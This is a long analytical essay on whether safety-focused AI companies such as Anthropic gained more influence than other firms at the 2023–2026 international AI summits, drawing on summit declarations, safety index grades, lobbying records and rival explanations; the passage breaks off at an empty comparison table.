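# Did safety-focused AI developers have more influence at the international AI summits than other firms?

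## The summits, the companies and what counts as influence

Between November 2023 and February 2026, the United Kingdom, South Korea, France and India hosted a series of international summits on artificial intelligence. Heads of government and ministers attended, as did the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Governments issued a declaration or statement each time, and companies signed separate commitments about their own conduct.

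Some of these companies, Anthropic above all, say that reducing severe AI risk is a main reason they exist. A common defence of this position, the seat-at-the-table argument, is that governments listen more to those who build frontier models, so an organisation that cares about safety should build them. The summits offer a way to test this argument, because companies with very different attitudes to risk attended the same meetings and signed the same documents. If the argument is right, the safety-focused companies should have had more influence than the others.

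### The four summits

The United Kingdom convened the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Its purpose, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), was to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, and about 150 representatives attended. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. The text, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The main text involving companies was the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement from the second day. In it, ten countries and the EU, without China, backed government involvement in testing new models, together with ten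 industry participants: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. By then, the summits' purpose had widened beyond safety. The UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), which ten countries and the EU agreed to, treats safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals of equal standing. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments), promising to publish policies for handling severe risks, and four more joined later.

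France held the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The government statement, as released by the Prime Minister of Canada, mentions advancing the public interest and bridging digital divides. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India, lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as endorsers. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to endorse it. The closest company equivalent to the statement was a coalition on AI's environmental footprint, led by France and two UN bodies. The French Ministry for Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) reports that 37 of the coalition's 91 partners were technology companies.

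India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026, the first of the series in the Global South, and focused it on development and the spread of useful applications. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reported 88 endorsers of the declaration just after the summit, and by the end of April Singh and colleagues counted 92 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. This time the United States, the United Kingdom and China all endorsed it. Thirteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and the Indian developer Sarvam AI, signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which cover usage data and multilingual evaluation.

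Singh and colleagues counted references to "AI safety" in the four government texts and found 15 at Bletchley, 14 at Seoul, 6 in Paris and none in New Delhi. The counts are a crude measure of the summits' drift away from safety.

### Voluntary texts and powerful hosts

All of these texts are voluntary. The UK government recorded at the time that several participants at Bletchley suggested voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. More than two years later, the New Delhi Declaration still referred to "voluntary and non-binding guidelines and principles", in the copy published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade. Signing therefore requires rather little of a company, and a long list of signatories is weak evidence that any one of them shaped the text.

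The host has far more control than any guest. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo written shortly before the Paris summit, describes possible ways to run the summits. In the loosest arrangement, the host decides the invitations and sets the primary agenda. The series had run much like this until then, and the memo calls it improvised and dependent on host nations' ability to organise complex events quickly and secure commitments. The British government, for example, published its five objectives for Bletchley on 4 September 2023, two months before the guests arrived. The memo recommends a more permanent structure, with the leading AI companies admitted to the core track. Two of its thirty authors worked at Google DeepMind, although it notes that authorship does not imply agreement with every recommendation.

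Governments also settle the wording early, among themselves. According to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), the EU's member governments finished voting to endorse the Paris statement on 6 February, four days before the summit opened. The Council's papers also include a revised draft of the New Delhi Declaration with the list of endorsers still blank. A chief executive's speech at the Paris summit could hardly have changed the statement. A company that wanted different wording had to reach a government in the preceding weeks, mostly out of public view, which makes any influence hard to observe.

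### Access and influence

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. The Bletchley Declaration uses nearly the same wording. The standard rises as models improve, so a model at the frontier in 2023 is well behind it now. The definition refers only to capability, so a company can qualify as a frontier developer whatever it thinks about risk. A *safety-focused developer* is a company that builds frontier models and presents reducing severe AI risk as a main reason for its existence. The term describes a company's public identity without judging its conduct.

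*Access* means being invited, consulted or asked to sign. *Influence* means a change in a summit's agenda, text or follow-up that would not have happened without the company. Guest lists and signatures record access, but influence is harder to establish because we can't observe how, for example, the Bletchley summit would have gone without Anthropic.

The New Delhi summit shows how far apart access and influence can be. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, posed for a group photograph with Prime Minister Narendra Modi, the heads of Google and OpenAI, and the chief AI officer of Meta, as the Daily Excelsior reported in *Ashwini Vaishnaw Announces ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments’* (2026). Despite this visible access, the declaration did not contain the word "safety". Mark Brakel, director of policy at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan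 that risks from child safety to loss of control came up in the corridors with great urgency but "didn't make it to the official outcome". Brakel wanted a stronger text, but the declaration's wording supports his account. Anthropic may have shaped something else at the summit, such as the commitment on usage data, but the photograph establishes only that Amodei was there, on the same footing as Meta's representative.

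### Which companies count as safety-focused

Anthropic is the clearest example of a safety-focused developer. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and it has described itself from the start as a safety and research company.

Google DeepMind is harder to classify. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, records that DeepMind began in London in 2010 and that Google bought it in 2014. DeepMind has long been concerned about the risks of advanced AI, but its owner, Alphabet, is one of the largest companies in the world, and a government may invite DeepMind in order to have Alphabet there. The Bletchley testing statement lists Google and Google DeepMind as separate participants, so one corporate group filled two of the ten industry places. Alphabet's size would explain DeepMind's access just as well as its safety work would,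 so that access is poor evidence about whether being known for safety gives a company more influence.

Whether OpenAI counts as a safety-focused developer is disputed. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a non-profit to build artificial general intelligence for the benefit of humanity. In its submission to the Bletchley summit, OpenAI presented itself as a safety organisation. It said it planned to give 20% of the computing power it had secured by June 2023 to research on aligning superintelligence, and that it was setting up a team to track dangerous capabilities. Critics say the company's commercial and political behaviour doesn't match such statements. Its classification matters a good deal for the comparison because OpenAI was also the best-known AI company in the world when the summits began.

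These labels can be checked against measures of what companies do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies from A+ to F. The table also includes scores from the *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous July.

| Company | Overall grade, 2026 | Score, 2026 | Score, 2025 | Safety frameworks, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 2.64 | B- |
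| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.10 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 1.76 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.06 | C- |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D- | 0.88 | 0.62 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | not graded | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 1.23 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 0.37 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | not graded | F |

The top three companies are the same in both years, in the same order. The drop from Google DeepMind to Meta (0.69 points) is slightly larger than the full range from Anthropic to Google DeepMind (0.65), so the scores separate this group from the rest roughly as the public labels do, provided that OpenAI is included in the group.

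The grades come from seven outside reviewers, mostly academics, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger and the governance scholar Robert Trager. They judged 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, and the institute averaged their marks. The institute is hardly neutral, as Axios pointed out in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. It has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral complained to Axios that the method penalises open-weight models, whose users add their own safeguards. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, and they are the bottom four in the table. Careless companies may be more likely to ignore surveys, or ignoring the survey may itself lower the grade. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the firms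 that matter most for a comparison with Anthropic, have no grade.

British and Korean officials also could not have used the index to choose guests, because the Future of Life Institute first issued it in November 2024, after both Bletchley and Seoul. The index supports the modest claim that the safety-focused label tracks a real difference in practice between companies, but a high ranking does not mean that a company is safe. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development near danger thresholds. The institute also names OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as companies whose reassuring public statements diverge from their commercial conduct and their stance on legislation. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve developers and calculated that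 a company adopting every leading practice found among its peers would reach 54%, three times the median of about 18%.

### How to infer influence from public evidence

The index ranks companies by safety practice, and Singh and colleagues compare the summits' texts and endorsers. Neither ranks companies by their influence on the summits, so that influence has to be inferred from public documents.

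The most direct way to assess influence is to compare what a company asked for with what the final text contains, a method political scientists call preference attainment. If a company publicly requested a measure that its rivals opposed, and the measure then appeared, the match is some evidence of influence. But a company may ask for what the host already intends to do. The British objectives of September 2023 already included safety measures for individual companies and joint work on evaluating models. A developer that called for model testing in October would therefore have found it in the November statement even if officials had ignored the request. The method also misses private requests, which leave no public record, and it may miss cases where a company blocked a clause it opposed, because the final text may show no sign of this.

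Another approach is to trace an idea back to the first appearance of a distinctive phrase or mechanism, then follow the steps by which it reached the summit. This can show that a company's document came before a government's, but it can't easily show where the idea began. According to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, the government, which hosted the Bletchley summit, encouraged developers to publish their safety policies beforehand. Seven did so on 27 October 2023, the day the government published its own paper on such policies, and summit participants then urged all frontier developers to do the same. People also move between the institutions concerned. Krueger, who grades companies for the index, was a founding research director at the British government's AI institute, while Trager and another of the reviewers, Yi Zeng, wrote the memo on the future of the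 summits with the two Google DeepMind employees. In such a small field, several people may share an idea before anyone publishes it, so the earliest publication may only identify who wrote it down first.

The last method compares companies that are alike in most respects but were treated differently, or companies that differ in safety practice but were treated the same. Bletchley offers an example of the second kind. Neither xAI nor Mistral was among the seven developers whose safety policies the UK government listed, yet both appear alongside Anthropic in the testing statement, so publishing a policy was evidently not a condition of taking part. Such comparisons help to separate safety identity from other things that might attract a host, but the sample is tiny, with ten industry names, or nine if Google counts once. No two of the companies differ in only one respect, since they vary in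 nationality, size, technical capability and personal contacts as well as attitudes to risk. Outsiders can also nearly always observe only invitations and signatures, which are evidence of access.

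## The case that safety-focused developers had more influence

Supporters of the seat-at-the-table argument expect a safety-focused developer's presence in a meeting to change what the meeting produces. For this to work, governments must listen more to companies that build frontier models than to people who don't. The safety-focused company must use that attention to ask for stronger safeguards and say things that the other companies would not. It must also have no other way of getting the same hearing. If a research institute or campaign group could have got the same hearing, the company did not need to build a technology it considers dangerous in order to be heard.

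The argument has no standard written version. In online discussions among people interested in AI safety, some say they have made the argument, and at least one can't recall hearing it. The fullest version combines statements from several people who each defend part of it.

### The argument in its supporters' words

In *Anthropic Against Itself*, a commentary from late 2025, Leicht writes, "To stay relevant to any conversation, a company has to stay at the frontier." He argues that a developer can see how people use and misuse its models, which outsiders mostly cannot, and that its warnings carry more weight because it makes its money from the technology and so has some incentive not to raise false alarms. He expects this advantage to grow if companies keep their most capable models for internal use, where few others can examine them.

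The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave similar reasons in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, which announced his move in November 2025. He thinks frontier companies are unusually well placed to explain the technical situation to decision-makers and to advocate for the right regulations and pauses. He also suggests that Anthropic's position as an industry leader may lend unusual credibility to its views on misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue goals nobody intended.

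The nearest official equivalent is Anthropic's *Policy*, the company's current statement on regulation. Anthropic says that AI "should not be governed by the industry alone" and wants governments to require companies to publish their evaluations of catastrophic risk. It also claims a "front-row seat" to the technology, but this is a claim to know more than others, which is weaker than a claim that governments listen to it more.

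Leicht also says that when Anthropic backs a bill, legislators can point to industry support for a measure that opponents would otherwise dismiss as an attempt to slow AI down. He summarises the reasoning behind closed doors as "if Anthropic is on board, it can't be that toxic". An activist's endorsement does not have this effect because everyone expects it.

Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that July that there were ways of reducing risk "you can only do if you're a competitive frontier AI company". He said such a company can develop safety measures cheap enough for rivals to copy, push rivals to compete on responsibility, and tell the world how its models behave. None of these is lobbying, although the summary in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025)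 adds prototyping policies that regulators could make compulsory.

Karnofsky also hedged the claim. He said a company with the most powerful or popular models was in a "much better position" to do these things, and that other organisations were doing excellent work. He also pointed out that he is married to Anthropic's president and is not neutral.

Karnofsky's main example fits the argument rather badly. He thinks low risk is impossible without government policy, but he expects faster progress from pressing companies directly, because in government every interested party fights over every line. He compares this with the campaign for cage-free eggs, in which advocates funded by Open Philanthropy won pledges from grocers and restaurant chains much more easily than they could have won legislation. But those advocates were not egg producers. They got a hearing by protesting and asking for something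 affordable, so the example suggests that outsiders can change an industry too. Karnofsky would presumably answer that someone has to work out which AI safety measures are affordable, and that a developer can do this best.

The seat-at-the-table argument was also not Anthropic's main stated reason for building. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023) gives research as a major reason for the company's existence. It argues that large models differ in kind from small ones, so a safety organisation needs large models to study. It also says that if safety proved close to impossible, Anthropic would gather the evidence and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous systems. This plan assumes that those institutions would listen. The research argument holds even if they would not, so a poor showing at the summits would count only against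 the argument for a seat at the table, not against the case for research.

### The race to the top

Amodei makes a related but distinct argument that a company can change its rivals by example, in a *race to the top*. The company shows that a developer can be both safe and commercially successful, and customers and job applicants come to prefer it. Rivals then have to improve their own safety or lose business and staff. Amodei has said of such a company that "the gravitational pull you exert is so great". Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists "Ignite a race to the top on safety" as one of the company's seven values.

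A race to the top depends on persuading competitors, so it could succeed even if no government ever held a summit. Under the seat-at-the-table argument, developers persuade officials, who then change what they ask of every company. Amodei's version of the race to the top also involves government, since he counts the regulatory environment among the pressures on rivals and hopes that Anthropic's voluntary policy will eventually inspire binding rules.

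The essay *Don't rely on a race to the top* points out that Meta published a safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did. It treats the delay as a sign that competition works slowly and argues for a regulatory minimum alongside it, while granting that Anthropic has never called a race to the top sufficient. But in the meantime Meta had signed the Seoul commitments, which required such a framework. That promise to governments may explain Meta's decision better than a wish to keep up with Anthropic. If so, the remaining question is whether Anthropic influenced the promise.

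### What the companies lobbied for

It is easier to check whether a safety-focused company asks for stronger safeguards in legislation than at the summits, because companies write public letters about bills and journalists report on their lobbying. The Future of Life Institute compiled a record of such letters and reports up to July 2025 for its safety index. It covers the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI; SB 1047, a California bill on severe risks from the largest models; the RAISE Act, a New York bill on similar risks; and federal preemption, meaning a national law that would override the states' AI laws.

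| Company | EU AI Act, 2022–23 | SB 1047, 2024 | RAISE Act, 2025 | Federal preemption, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No public information | Sought changes, then gave cautious support | No entry | Opposed |
| Google and Google DeepMind | Against "high-risk" status for general-purpose models | Opposed | Linked trade groups opposed | Supported |
| OpenAI | Against strict duties for general-purpose models | Opposed | No entry | Supported |
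| Meta | Against strict duties; wanted open-source models exempt | Opposed | Linked trade groups opposed | Supported |
| xAI | No public information | Elon Musk supported | No entry | No public information |

A gap in the table means only that the institute recorded no public position, so the company may still have taken part in the dispute. A trade group may also take a position that some of its members dislike. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, took sides over SB 1047 and publicly attacked Anthropic's proposals as a move from "Big Tech's playbook". Still, the main positions come largely from the companies' own letters and consultation responses, and they are unfavorable to the argument.

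Google's record is almost the same as Meta's. In Brussels, Google argued that duties should fall on the businesses that put a model to use, and in California it warned that testing requirements and state oversight would fragment regulation. Some of these documents come from Google as a whole, so staff at Google DeepMind may have wanted stricter rules than Google asked for. OpenAI, the other company near the top of the safety index, also opposed SB 1047 and wanted Congress to override the states.

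Anthropic's public position on SB 1047 was closer to that of xAI, which the institute's reviewers have since given an F. Musk endorsed the bill more plainly than Amodei did, saying California "should probably pass" it. Leicht calls Anthropic the only major company that did not reject the bill outright, but this overlooks Musk's endorsement. A strong safety reputation was evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for supporting the bill.

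SB 1047 is also the best-documented case of Anthropic changing a text. The original bill required developers to write safety protocols that gave "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe, and let the state sue a company before any harm had occurred. Anthropic asked legislators to drop this kind of enforcement and hold companies liable for actual catastrophes instead. It also opposed a new state agency with the power to set and enforce safety requirements. Anthropic argued that a law defining best practice at that stage might lock in the wrong practices, because its own safety policy was less than a year old and applying it to a first product launch had exposed many ambiguities.

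Legislators accepted much of what Anthropic requested in its letter. Critics counted nine requests and found that the amended bill met five in full and three in part. Amodei then wrote to the governor that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but he did not formally support it, and the governor vetoed it.

The episode is good evidence that legislators listen to a frontier developer. It is much weaker evidence that the developer uses that influence to obtain stronger safeguards, because the Future of Life Institute concluded that the changes softened key provisions. Some people who believed that gaining such influence was Anthropic's whole purpose felt that the company had undermined that purpose. Anthropic's defenders can reply that a weaker bill with some industry support was more likely to become law. That was a reasonable judgment in the summer of 2024, though the bill did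 not become law.

Anthropic was asking for much less regulation by 2025 than it had before the summits began. In July 2023, Amodei told the US Senate that companies should have to test and audit models during training and meet set standards before release. Anthropic's later *The need for transparency in frontier AI* proposes "flexible, lightweight requirements" centred on a published safety framework similar to its own policy. Anthropic noted that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already had comparable frameworks. Such a law would have required little new of these companies, but it would have bound any developer that had not published a framework.

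Anthropic goes further still on its current policy page. It says transparency alone is not enough for the most serious risks, and it wants developers of the most capable models to test for those risks, engage independent evaluators, and disclose safety incidents. It also says it advocated for California's SB 53 (a 2025 transparency law), the RAISE Act, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and a bill in Illinois.

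The mention of the RAISE Act is a little surprising, because Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, criticised the bill in 2025 for exposing smaller companies to multi-million-dollar fines. Its defenders replied that it applied only to developers spending more than $100 million on computing power for training. Either Anthropic changed its mind or later changes to the bill addressed its objections.

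Anthropic's position on preemption is much clearer. It argued in 2025 that states should keep the authority to set safety and transparency standards, while Google, Meta and OpenAI wanted a single national framework. This is the best evidence in the record that a safety-focused company takes positions others won't, though Amodei wanted the state laws to focus narrowly on transparency.

### Would it use its access well?

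Some critics think the lobbying record was predictable. Staying at the frontier takes enormous amounts of computing power, which only large technology companies and investors can pay for, and these backers expect a return. A developer that gave up too much revenue for safety would lose their funding to a less careful rival and fall behind, so any company still at the frontier will behave like an ordinary profit-seeking business, whatever its founders believe. On this view, the backing a company needs to gain influence also stops it from using that influence well. The critics cite Anthropic's opposition to a clause in SB 1047 on customer checks, which they say mattered far more to Amazon, its investor and partner, than to Anthropic.

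The theory doesn't easily explain Anthropic's position on preemption, since one light national rule would presumably have suited its business as well as any other company's. Leicht adds that Anthropic kept its distance from the Trump administration, somewhat to its own detriment, when other technology companies moved closer. He concludes that it takes its values seriously enough to act on them even when doing so hurts the company. Critics attribute the better parts of its record to the need to keep safety-minded staff. They may be right, but the seat-at-the-table argument doesn't require pure motives, since a company can ask for stronger safeguards even if it does so to keep its researchers happy.

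Carlsmith offers a more cautious defence. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, partly because he feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without the company. Yet he is wary of hopes that depend on Anthropic doing the right thing when this would significantly harm its business, especially if the harm would be crippling. He also thinks he might have pushed harder for regulation than Anthropic has. These reservations limit the argument more than its supporters usually admit. It can hold for requests that cost a company little, as voluntary summit commitments usually do, but it becomes doubtful as safeguards become expensive.

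Critics also say that contacts in Washington and the EU describe Anthropic as more hostile to regulation in private than in public. These contacts have declined to be named or to give details of particular meetings, so the claim remains hearsay. It is still relevant because officials settled the wording of the summit texts in private, and Anthropic's public statements may not reflect what it told them.

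Leicht worries instead that Anthropic has taken on roles that each make sense but conflict with one another, even if it acts in good faith. Besides developing frontier models, Anthropic tries to provide neutral information on AI's effects, advocate particular policies, and stay willing to stand apart from the government of the day. When it published details of a cyber-espionage campaign that had used its Claude Code tool, some critics saw an attempt to promote regulation. Once officials know that a company wants a certain law, they discount any alarming evidence it brings them. The company may then feel pressed to publish something even more alarming.

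Political distance can also reduce a company's access to government. Leicht mentions that Anthropic was not invited to a high-level White House event on AI, and that the administration's AI adviser, David Sacks, had repeatedly criticised it in public. So two parts of the seat-at-the-table argument conflict. A company is useful in discussions because it says unwelcome things, but saying them can keep it from being invited, even if, like Anthropic, it builds frontier models.

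Leicht regards the roles as intellectually consistent, since someone who believed in AI's promise and feared its risks would probably act much as Anthropic does. He advises the company to do less politics and concentrate on supplying trustworthy evidence, which he thinks few others can do. He doubts the value of its political work because its attempt at compromise on SB 1047 failed and SB 53 might well have passed without its help. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic should be careful about using its credibility to issue warnings, which implies that it should sometimes do so. A company that never asked for anything would keep its reputation for neutrality, but it would do little to show that having a say in policy is worthwhile. Judging by its current list of laws and proposals, Anthropic has chosen to keep advocating.

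### What the argument predicts for the summits

If governments listen to companies because they build frontier models, Anthropic should have had more access to the summits than its size explains. The comparison is clearest in 2023, when Anthropic was tiny compared with Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google. Equal access for xAI and Mistral would also fit this prediction, but it would make the argument less attractive, because companies that care little about safety could gain the same access by building capable models.

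If safety-focused developers had more influence, the summit texts should also be closer to what Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed than to what Meta, Microsoft or Amazon proposed. The lobbying record suggests that the companies disagreed most sharply over binding law, which the summits did not produce. This comparison therefore has to rest on narrower disagreements, such as whether to commit to stopping development above a stated level of danger.

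Anthropic's influence should have increased over time as well, since its models were far more capable in February 2026 than in November 2023. If a safety-focused company had its greatest influence at the first summit and less at each of the next three, that would be hard to reconcile with the idea that having capable models gets a developer heard. The argument also implies that people with similar proposals but no models of their own should have achieved less.

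## Three rival explanations: model capability, market size and the host's aims

Anthropic's presence at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 is weak evidence that a reputation for safety gives a company more say, because any of three other things could have won it a place. It had one of the better language models, Amazon and Google had invested in it, and its chief executive wanted to discuss the severe risks that Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, had chosen as the summit's subject. Governments may simply listen to the companies with the most advanced models, the largest companies, or the companies that suit their existing plans.

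### Model capability

Shortly before Bletchley, Sunak pointed out that the only people testing frontier models were those building them, and said governments should not rely on companies "marking their own homework". But officials need access to a model to test it, and usually only the developer can provide that. Jack Clark of Anthropic, whom Ritchie and colleagues quote, said that when the company gave Britain's new AI Safety Institute access for testing, the institute could run tests immediately and on a large scale. A minister planning such an institute needs the cooperation of every company whose models it should test, including any that regard testing as a nuisance.

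Few companies develop the most capable AI models. The computing power used for these models was growing about fourfold each year, according to Ritchie and colleagues. Supporters of "frontier AI regulation" therefore argued in 2023 that governments could focus on a handful of developers and leave most AI companies alone.

Politicians also rely on developers to explain the technology. The New York Times, quoted in Mother Jones, reported that American lawmakers without technical expertise increasingly depended on Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google to explain AI and help write rules for it. "We're not experts," said Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California. Microsoft was worth more than a hundred times as much as Anthropic at the time, yet lawmakers consulted both. Critics say developers benefit when politicians think AI is too complicated to regulate without the developers' help,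 but politicians who believe this will still consult them.

Under the capability explanation, as in the seat-at-the-table argument, companies get heard because they build frontier models, but a reputation for safety makes no difference. Applied strictly, this explains very little of the Bletchley guest list. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, found that OpenAI's GPT-4 was the most capable language model for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, so a summit only for the developer of the best model would have included only OpenAI. Officials may have cared more about which companies would soon reach the frontier, which would be a sensible basis for invitations. But their expectations are hard to check, and in 2023 almost any well-funded AI start-up could have looked promising.

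### Market size

Large companies can offer governments investment, data centres and cloud services, and can afford full-time lobbyists. Peter Kyle, who became Britain's technology secretary after Labour won the July 2024 election, said he was dealing with companies "outspending our entire British state" on innovation, and that ministers had to treat them with the statecraft they had previously reserved for other countries.

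Labour had promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but it did not fully commit to a bill in its first parliamentary session. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that fear of losing investment, particularly from the United States, may have been one reason. A company planning to build a data centre in Britain would have this kind of leverage even if its models were mediocre and it cared little about safety.

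Large companies can also outspend their critics. *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, Marsh's article for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, compares the €113 million that technology companies spent on lobbying the EU in a year with the roughly €2 million a year that the European AI & Society Fund spends on advocacy. This sets a whole industry against a single philanthropic fund, and both figures concern Brussels. They make it plausible that large companies could be present wherever officials discussed AI, but they don't establish what those companies obtained at the summits.

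Many campaigners thought large companies had taken over the Bletchley summit before it began. On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners, including the Trades Union Congress, Amnesty International and Mozilla, sent Sunak an open letter. Cantwell-Corn (2023) reported in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* that the signatories called the summit a "closed door event" that focused too much on remote existential risks. They wanted governments to deal with existing harms, such as dismissal by algorithm, unfair profiling for loans and discredited predictive policing. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group, which helped to coordinate the letter, accused the government of allowing businesses that profit from AI "to set the UK's agenda".

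Some attendees agreed. Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* reported that 11 attending organisations published their own letter, arguing that the summit neglected discrimination, economic displacement and exploitation. Marietje Schaake of Stanford University warned about "capture by companies". The article also noted that the official schedule used the term "frontier AI", which echoed the name of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft had formed a few months earlier.

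The critics had good grounds for saying that companies had a bigger place at Bletchley than unions or human rights groups, but they were less careful about which companies they meant. They complained that the agenda focused on catastrophic risk, which was a particular concern of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. That focus counts against the idea that market size decided the agenda. Meta was far larger than either OpenAI or Anthropic, but its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, signed a separate letter that week calling for openness in AI. A summit that followed Meta's priorities would probably have paid more attention to open models and less to catastrophic risk.

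One reply is that the largest companies were happy with any agenda that kept attention away from present harms. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that it "immediately set off red flags" for her when so many companies readily accepted an approach based on risks. She may have been right about their motives, but companies can be content with an agenda without having changed it. The open letter doesn't show whether they changed it either, because its signatories wrote before the summit and were judging the guest list and the programme.

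Complaints about corporate power have continued. Nadesalingam, in *Has Big Tech hijacked the AI summits?*, compares the recent summits to a trade fair and says that many hundreds of people from industry attended in New Delhi, compared with about 150 academics. He treats Bletchley as a serious meeting and the later summits as a decline, though campaigners at the time accused Big Tech of dominating Bletchley too. He also mentions that Narendra Modi appeared in discussions before the New Delhi summit with the chief executives of Indian technology companies, including Wipro and Mindtree. These companies mainly sell IT services, so the capability of their models can't explain why they were invited. Their size might explain it, but so might Modi's wish to promote Indian industry.

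Other writers see the same problem beyond the summits. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Stanger, 2026) argues that a small number of private firms are effectively writing a new constitution. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *The Fight Over AI Is Really a Fight Over Who Governs* criticises an American order on AI under which companies take part by invitation. The developers who help design the framework also help choose who else may join. If summit organisers choose participants in a similar way, the companies at the first summit have an advantage at later ones, whatever the reason for their first invitation.

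### The host's aims

The British government had its own reasons for wanting a summit. In 2018, a House of Lords committee had proposed a global meeting on the ethical use of AI, which it hoped to hold in London by the end of 2019. After leaving the EU, Britain was looking for an independent role in technology policy, and in 2021 the government published a plan to become "a global AI superpower". Sunak wanted the country to be the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation". He said that the £100 million for his taskforce was more than any other country had spent on AI safety, and that the summit's priority was to agree the first international statement on the risks, as Computer Weekly reported.

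For this plan, Sunak needed companies that would publicly agree that the risks were serious, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were willing to do so. Their reputations for safety would then have helped them, but only because Sunak had chosen to focus on safety. A host who wanted investment or cheaper public services would have had little use for them and might have preferred other companies.

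The decision to invite China shows how much the host's judgment mattered. Hawks in Sunak's party opposed the invitation, while his team believed an agreement without China would mean much less. Neither side was concerned with how capable Chinese models were or how much Chinese developers cared about safety.

The host's aims are hard to treat as a rival explanation because companies may have helped to shape them. In March 2023, the government's white paper on AI put growth ahead of emerging risks and called specific regulation of large general-purpose models premature. Ministers originally set up the £100 million taskforce to build national capabilities and encourage the adoption of safe and reliable AI. In May, the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI met Sunak, discussed existential risk and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. In June, Sunak announced the summit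 and refocused the taskforce on safety under Ian Hogarth, an entrepreneur who had publicly warned against a race to build artificial general intelligence.

This sequence is the best reason to think that safety-focused developers influenced the summit before anyone drafted a text, but it is far from conclusive. That same spring, the Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's most respected researchers, left Google to speak freely about the dangers. A parliamentary committee had also proposed what the chief executives were suggesting five years earlier. Sunak may have needed no persuading, or the companies may have persuaded him because ChatGPT had just made their technology famous.

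It is also too easy to invent the host's aims afterwards, because someone can think of a purpose for any guest list. We should instead rely on aims that governments published in advance, and check whether different companies got access when those aims changed. Matt Clifford's career is a small example of how quickly aims can change. He led the preparations for Bletchley under Sunak, and the next government asked him to find ways for Britain to profit from AI. The four summits offer a better test because their hosts published different priorities.

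### Companies that separate the explanations

When a company is large, capable and useful to the host, we can learn little from its invitation about which of these qualities mattered. Companies that are strong in one respect and weak in another are more informative. The table below compares ten of them at the time of the first and most recent summits.

Capability is measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one number. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. GPT-4 scored 125.8. Only differences between scores are meaningful. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling in the length of task a model could complete, as measured by the testing organisation METR.

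Value means market value for listed companies and the price investors paid in funding rounds for private ones. The table uses broad bands because private valuations are uncertain and share prices move.

| Company | Known mainly for | Capability, late 2023 | Capability, early 2026 | Value, November 2023 | Value, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
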